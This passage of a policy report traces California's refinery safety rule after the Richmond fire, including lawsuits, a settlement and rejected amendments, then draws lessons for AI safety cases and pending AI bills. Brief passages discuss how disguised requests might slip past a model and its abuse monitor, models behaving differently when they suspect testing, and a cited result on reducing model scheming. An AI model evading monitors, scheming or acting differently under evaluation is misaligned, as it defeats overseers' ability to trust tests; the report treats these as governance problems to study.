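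The state made more measurable progress on pay. The CSB had found that Cal/OSHA's inspectors earned 46 percent less than people in equivalent refinery jobs. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* for R22, a December 2021 survey found that engineers in the state's refinery unit earned an average of $124,512, about 10 percent less than the $138,280 average for chemical engineers in the petroleum industry. Cal/OSHA argued that its benefits were better. The CSB accepted this and closed R22 in April 2022. The summary doesn't give the number of inspectors in the unit or how long they spent at each refinery.

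In R23, the CSB asked California to collect standardized safety indicators, publish annual reports that identified trends and poor performers, and use the data to decide where to send inspectors. R23 stayed open until March 16, 2026. As evidence for closing it, *Board Action Report* (Messer, 2026) mainly cites revised audit checklists and a public form on which refineries report indicators to CalEPA and local agencies each year. The memo does not mention any state report that analyzes the indicators or any use of them to direct inspections.

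### Results so far

There is little evidence on whether the rule has reduced accidents. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* for the 2025 amendments, the California Department of Industrial Relations wrote that refineries had complied "with significant improvements in safety performance" but that the industry "continues to experience significant upset events". It gave no figures for either claim.

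On October 2, 2025, an explosion at Chevron's El Segundo refinery rattled windows nearby and sent columns of flame into the air. One explosion does not prove that the rule has failed, because California's 11 refineries are too few for a year or two of accidents to establish a trend. Refineries also had until October 2022 to finish their first damage mechanism reviews and controls analyses, and repairs that need a shutdown can come later, so some of the recommended improvements may not yet have been in place in 2025.

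Gross (2026), in *Northern California Community Wants Stronger Oversight of Dangerous Refineries Nearby*, reported that residents at a community meeting in a small Bay Area town called for stronger enforcement and more openness about refinery risks, both of which R21 had asked for.

### The lawsuits and the settlement

The Western States Petroleum Association (WSPA), the state's main oil lobby, filed two lawsuits over the rule on July 9, 2019. In state court, it argued that section 5189.1 conflicted with the laws that authorized it and was neither necessary nor clear enough. In federal court, it argued that the National Labor Relations Act overrode the rule. That act requires employers to bargain with unions over participation in safety programs, and WSPA contended that a state therefore cannot simply give unions the right to choose who takes part.

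The two sides settled in September 2024, and WSPA dropped both cases. Cal/OSHA agreed to propose and support a set of amendments, according to a California Legislature analysis, and CalEPA agreed to propose changes to CalARP. The Standards Board did not promise to adopt the amendments after public comment, and WSPA could revive its lawsuits if the board refused. Inside Climate News' *‘Secret Deal’ in California Would Weaken Regulations for Oil Refineries* reported that union leaders and community advocates had no part in the talks.

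### The amendments of November 2025

The California Department of Industrial Relations opened the amendments to public comment on November 28, 2025, and the Standards Board held a hearing on January 15, 2026.

The amendment most relevant to Richmond concerned the definition of a "major change", which requires a refinery to carry out a damage mechanism review and a controls analysis. The existing definition covers any alteration that worsens a hazard, while the amended one would cover only alterations that take the process outside its established safe operating limits. Chevron's 1991 decision to retire the equipment that removed hydrogen sulfide would be a major change under the existing definition, but might not be under the amended one if the unit stayed within its limits.

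Another amendment would have let the controls team select the measures it judged most effective against all the hazards involved, rather than follow a fixed order of priorities. WSPA and others had objected that the fixed order prevented refineries from choosing what best suited a process. The change had some merit, since a measure that reduces one hazard can worsen another, but it would also have made a weaker kind of safeguard easier to justify. In one respect the amendment was stricter than the existing rule, because the team would have had to explain in writing why it did not recommend an inherently safer option.

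The amendments on worker participation drew the most opposition. A refinery's written plan, rather than the union, would have determined how employees joined safety teams. Employee representatives would have had to work on site, which would have excluded specialists from the national union. A refinery could have met its duty to let workers participate by giving advance notice and considering their input. The amendments would also have exempted small quantities of hazardous materials.

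The state described all this as clarification and put the total cost to the 11 refineries at $21,260.80. Its better argument was that if it left the rule alone, WSPA could go back to court and perhaps overturn it, and any refinery that Cal/OSHA cited could raise the same objections in its defense.

The BlueGreen Alliance (2025), a coalition of unions and environmental groups, objected that the amendments would weaken protections the state had painstakingly negotiated with WSPA after the fire. Choi and Plurkowski (2026), in *California shouldn’t let oil companies rewrite refinery safety rules*, also opposed the amendments, citing a recent string of refinery fires and chemical releases. Choi works for an environmental justice group, and Plurkowski leads the United Steelworkers local that represents workers at three Bay Area refineries.

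Workers' knowledge did go unused at Richmond. According to a legislative analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026), employees had told supervisors about corrosion, and a Cal/OSHA investigator recorded in 2011 that "operators get ignored". But managers had already heard from the inspectors and metallurgists who asked for a new pipe, and still refused. The limits on rejecting recommendations address that problem more directly than the choice of representatives does, and the amendments did not change those limits.

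### Senate Bill 966 and the Standards Board's vote

CalEPA finalized its amendments to CalARP in 2026. Plurkowski told CalMatters that "how quickly CalEPA folded" was part of the reason for Senate Bill 966. The regional Steelworkers sponsored the bill, and Senator Lena Gonzalez carried it. It would have put the existing provisions on worker participation, stop-work rights and anonymous hazard reports into state law, where the Standards Board could not weaken them. The bill did not cover the damage mechanism review or the other technical studies.

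WSPA opposed the bill, arguing that federal labor law overrode the union's right to select participants. Governor Gavin Newsom's Department of Finance also opposed it. Its *Bill Analysis* (2026) cited unbudgeted costs, a possible conflict with the amendments then under way and the risk of another lawsuit. The Senate passed the bill 30–9 in May, and the Assembly's appropriations committee approved it 11–4 on August 13. On August 31 Assembly Member Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file, and the full Assembly never voted on it.

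The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Agenda* (2026) scheduled the amendments to section 5189.1 for adoption on September 17, but the board rejected them unanimously, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Board Rejects Changes to Refinery Worker Safety Rules* (2026). The 2017 text therefore remains in force, including the workers' provisions. Gruenberg (2026), in *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant 'safety' plans*, dates the vote to September 18 and describes the settlement as a plan to bar union representatives from safety reviews. The amendments would have restricted who could represent workers and how those representatives were chosen, but would not have barred union representatives.

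CalEPA adopted its part of the settlement but the Standards Board refused to adopt its own, so California's two sets of refinery rules now differ. The refusal also gives WSPA the right to renew its lawsuits. After the vote, the BlueGreen Alliance urged the state's attorney general to defend the rule.

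## What the episode implies for safety cases in AI

California eventually required refineries to write better analyses but did not require a regulator to review them. Legislators now face a similar choice over advanced AI, because some researchers and companies want developers to make a safety case for a model before releasing it.

### Who writes the case and who decides

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of how safety cases could work for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The developer writes the case before a major decision, usually whether to deploy a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, which could be the company's leadership or a regulator.

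In one sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried, and supports this with test results and experts' judgments about which capabilities would be dangerous. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software that people use with the model. Once that allowance runs out, the developer must write a new case.

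The sketch is only an illustration. For more dangerous models, a developer would have to argue that the safeguards hold or that the model would not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably.

A government could collect safety cases for information only, or use them to judge whether a company has done enough about its risks. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the first option would let a regulator gain experience before taking on stronger powers. That may be optimistic, because Cal/OSHA can ask refineries for their analyses under the 2017 rule, but nothing in the rule requires it to read them.

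*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) proposes that regulators consider a "risk case", written by outside experts to argue that the model is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. The regulator would revoke its approval if new evidence undermined the developer's argument. The proposal partly answers Leveson's concern about confirmation bias.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises safety cases for frontier AI because they usually examine a model in isolation. It proposes that a safety case also cover the product that contains the model, the people who use it and the ethical trade-offs involved.

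### What companies and governments require now

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are the companies' own policies on catastrophic risk. Each company can revise its framework and judges its own compliance, so no regulator can reject the case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far in describing AI safety claims as relying entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select.

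California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, but no official has to approve the framework or the model.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a safety case regime. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. For each model that poses the most serious risks, they give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why those risks are acceptable and when that justification would no longer hold. They don't need approval before release, but under the Act the European Commission can require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

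*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026, none of which was law.

| Law or proposal | Who checks the company's work | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No mandatory outside reviewer | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The AI Office receives a report on each model | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
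| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |

The MONITOR Act would deny AI companies the "default right to operate" that the CSB's chairman complained about in the chemical industry. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, most resembles British inspection because officials would test the models themselves, even before a company used them internally. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says companies would also have to keep safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. Most of its measures would take effect after 18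 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

As Hashim and colleagues describe the three bills, a regulator could block a model because it appeared dangerous or, under the SAFE AI Act, because it did not meet a government standard. Britain's HSE can also reject an offshore operator's safety case because its argument is inadequate, before anyone has shown that the platform is dangerous. None of the bills clearly gives American officials that power over AI.

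### Where the comparison with Richmond holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) documents that AI researchers seeking lessons for domestic safety regulation from older industries have drawn heavily on nuclear power and aviation. They do not appear to have used the Chevron investigation, so the comparison here is this report's own.

The most direct parallel is that listing a safeguard does not show that it works. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes an AI assistant that watches how people use the model and flags suspected abuse to staff. On its own, that entry is no better than the "effective maintenance and inspection programs" in Chevron's 2009 hazard analysis, because it gives no reason to believe that the assistant catches much abuse.

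A developer arguing for the monitor would have to say how much abuse it needs to catch and then produce evidence that it catches that much. Outside testers could try to get dangerous help from the model, disguising their requests in ways the monitor's designers had not seen, and count how many attempts went unflagged. The developer would also need records of how fast staff responded to flags and how many they ignored. Testing only with familiar attacks would repeat Chevron's mistake of measuring its pipes mostly at the elbows, because a monitor is likely to do best on attacks its designers already know.

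The developer would also have to show how the monitor works alongside other safeguards. Suppose the model complies with 1 in 100 dangerous requests and the monitor misses 1 in 20 of those. If the two safeguards fail independently, 1 request in 2,000 succeeds unnoticed:

1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000

But a disguise that gets past the model may also get past a monitor built from a similar model. In the worst case, the monitor catches none of these requests and the figure remains 1 in 100. California's refinery rule addresses the same problem by requiring independent safeguards. A developer that merely listed the monitor might never learn which figure was more accurate.

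Richmond also shows that a document achieves little without a capable reviewer. In 2011, county inspectors accepted Chevron's unsupported answers. Safety cases can fail in the same way. Habli and colleagues cite the 2006 loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, in Afghanistan, after which a review warned that safety cases could become a paper exercise. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, argues that an AI bill's provisions may not improve safety without strict enforcement and expertise inside the regulator.

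The last item of R21, reproduced in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*, asked California to secure lasting funding for an independent, technically competent regulator. An AI regulator would have one advantage over Cal/OSHA, since only a handful of companies develop frontier models. But most of the experts work for those companies, and a developer may release several models between a refinery's major shutdowns. The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. These auditors may find problems the developer missed, but a developer has more influence over an auditor it hires than a refinery has over HSE.

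California has repeated with AI what it did with refineries, keeping the company's analysis and dropping the outside review. SB 1047, an earlier bill, would have required third-party audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Governor Newsom vetoed it but agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires the protocols but has none of those three provisions.

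The CSB cannot enforce its recommendations. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes an agency that could obtain the information it needs to find the cause of an AI incident and then require companies to adopt the changes it recommends. An agency with these powers could have made Chevron upgrade its piping after the 2007 failure. But it could also impose a poor remedy. The CSB's staff pressed for a whole new regime on evidence that two of the three board members wanted independent experts to examine first.

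### Where the comparison fails

British inspectors mostly judge whether risks are ALARP against established good practice, and little of it exists for AI. Feakins and colleagues count the absence of industry standards among the biggest obstacles to safety cases for AI.

They still think ALARP could help even where a model carries a tiny chance of an existential catastrophe, whose severity they describe as seemingly infinite, but it is hard to see how. Under the method in HSE's worked example, the expected loss would be infinite at any probability above zero, so no precaution would be grossly disproportionate, including never releasing the model. Someone would have to set a finite limit on the risk instead. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) specifies how bad a catastrophe must be, for example death or serious injury to more than 50 people, but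 it gives no probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Buhl and colleagues' sketch does give a probability, but tests alone could hardly confirm a figure as low as 1 in 10 million a year.

Buhl and colleagues favor safety cases for AI partly because nobody knows enough to write good detailed rules. But the same lack of knowledge is a problem for the whole proposal, because it leaves reviewers with little to judge a safety case against.

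AI is also harder to measure. An inspector with a gauge could have found the thin pipe at Richmond, and checking the pipe would not have changed its thickness. An AI model may behave differently when it suspects a test, and some models' outputs during evaluations have included such suspicions. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use. Feakins and colleagues cite a result in which OpenAI and Apollo Research used a training method to cut a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. The same doubt applies to that result.

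The refining industry has documented hazards such as sulfidation well, while AI developers have no comparable catalog. *Boiler Wrecks* notes that OpenAI's adversarial testing missed many capabilities that emerged after GPT-4's release. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), other safety-critical fields have long used past incidents to forecast new ones, but the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. A competent reviewer at Richmond mainly needed to check whether Chevron had dealt with a known danger, whereas an AI reviewer would also have to look for dangers the developer had not foreseen.

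### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York accept that safety cases could help with AI but think AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method. In established practice, work on a safety case starts when a system is being designed and continues until it is retired, while the AI versions concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it did not crash in tests. AI researchers who leave out those methods cannot cite the record of aviation or nuclear power as a reason to adopt safety cases.

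The Richmond fire supports this criticism. Inspection was a weak substitute for a better metal, which Chevron could have chosen when it installed or replaced the pipe. The AI equivalent might be to remove information about weapons from a model's training data instead of relying on a monitor to catch people who ask for it.

One reply is that AI researchers have considered the rest of a model's life cycle. Buhl and colleagues mention safety cases that begin before development, and Clymer and colleagues call for continuous monitoring after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge such passages but find them too brief. A stronger reply is that developers cannot yet predict a model's behavior from the way they trained it, so a safety case has to rely more on tests of the finished product than it would for an aircraft engine. Even so, this doesn't justify leaving the training decisions out of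 the case.

Two of the more specific objections are less convincing. Feakins and colleagues reject Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that regulators turn successful arguments into fixed standards, arguing that safety cases should stay flexible. But HSE has a flexible regime and still uses published standards as its main yardstick, and Feakins and colleagues also want industry standards for AI. They also note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. But they add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, whereas Clymer and colleagues want regulators to read both.

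The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected to safety cases altogether, arguing that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues rightly answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, gathered throughout development. However, Habli and colleagues concede that industries have adopted safety cases because they seem sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that they work. The CSB's staff also lacked conclusive evidence that safety cases work in 2014.

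### The case for rules and tests

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups urged the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards, and to require independent audits. A safety case regime could satisfy them only if officials decided how safe a model must be and could enforce that decision. If companies chose the level of safety as well as how to reach it, the regime would be the self-regulation the groups oppose.

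A Senate bill from 2025, S. 2938, relies on tests. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains that nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in a federal testing program and handed over whatever officials requested, including the model itself. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Officials would then have their own evidence instead of the company's account. The bill's text, on Congress.wiki, also directs officials to use the results to recommend standards and licensing requirements, which could gradually supply the good practice that AI reviewers lack. Models that can tell when they are being tested would weaken this approach, though they would also weaken most safety cases.

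Buhl and colleagues recognize that rules have advantages. The public can read them, regulators can apply them consistently, and companies know what they must do. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and a reviewer with wide discretion may be too lenient toward the industry. But rules go out of date, and a company that only has to follow them has little reason to do better.

The refinery rule gives some support to those who prefer specific requirements. Its provisions on working near a leak and on valid reasons for rejecting a recommendation would have constrained Chevron more than a general duty to argue that the plant was safe. The leak provision depends on knowledge of refineries that has no equivalent in AI, but the provision on rejecting recommendations could carry over more easily. A law could require a developer to give written technical reasons for rejecting a formal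 recommendation from its own safety staff or outside testers, and could exclude cost or a launch date as a sufficient reason. Legislators could adopt that rule before anyone agreed on how to prove a model safe.
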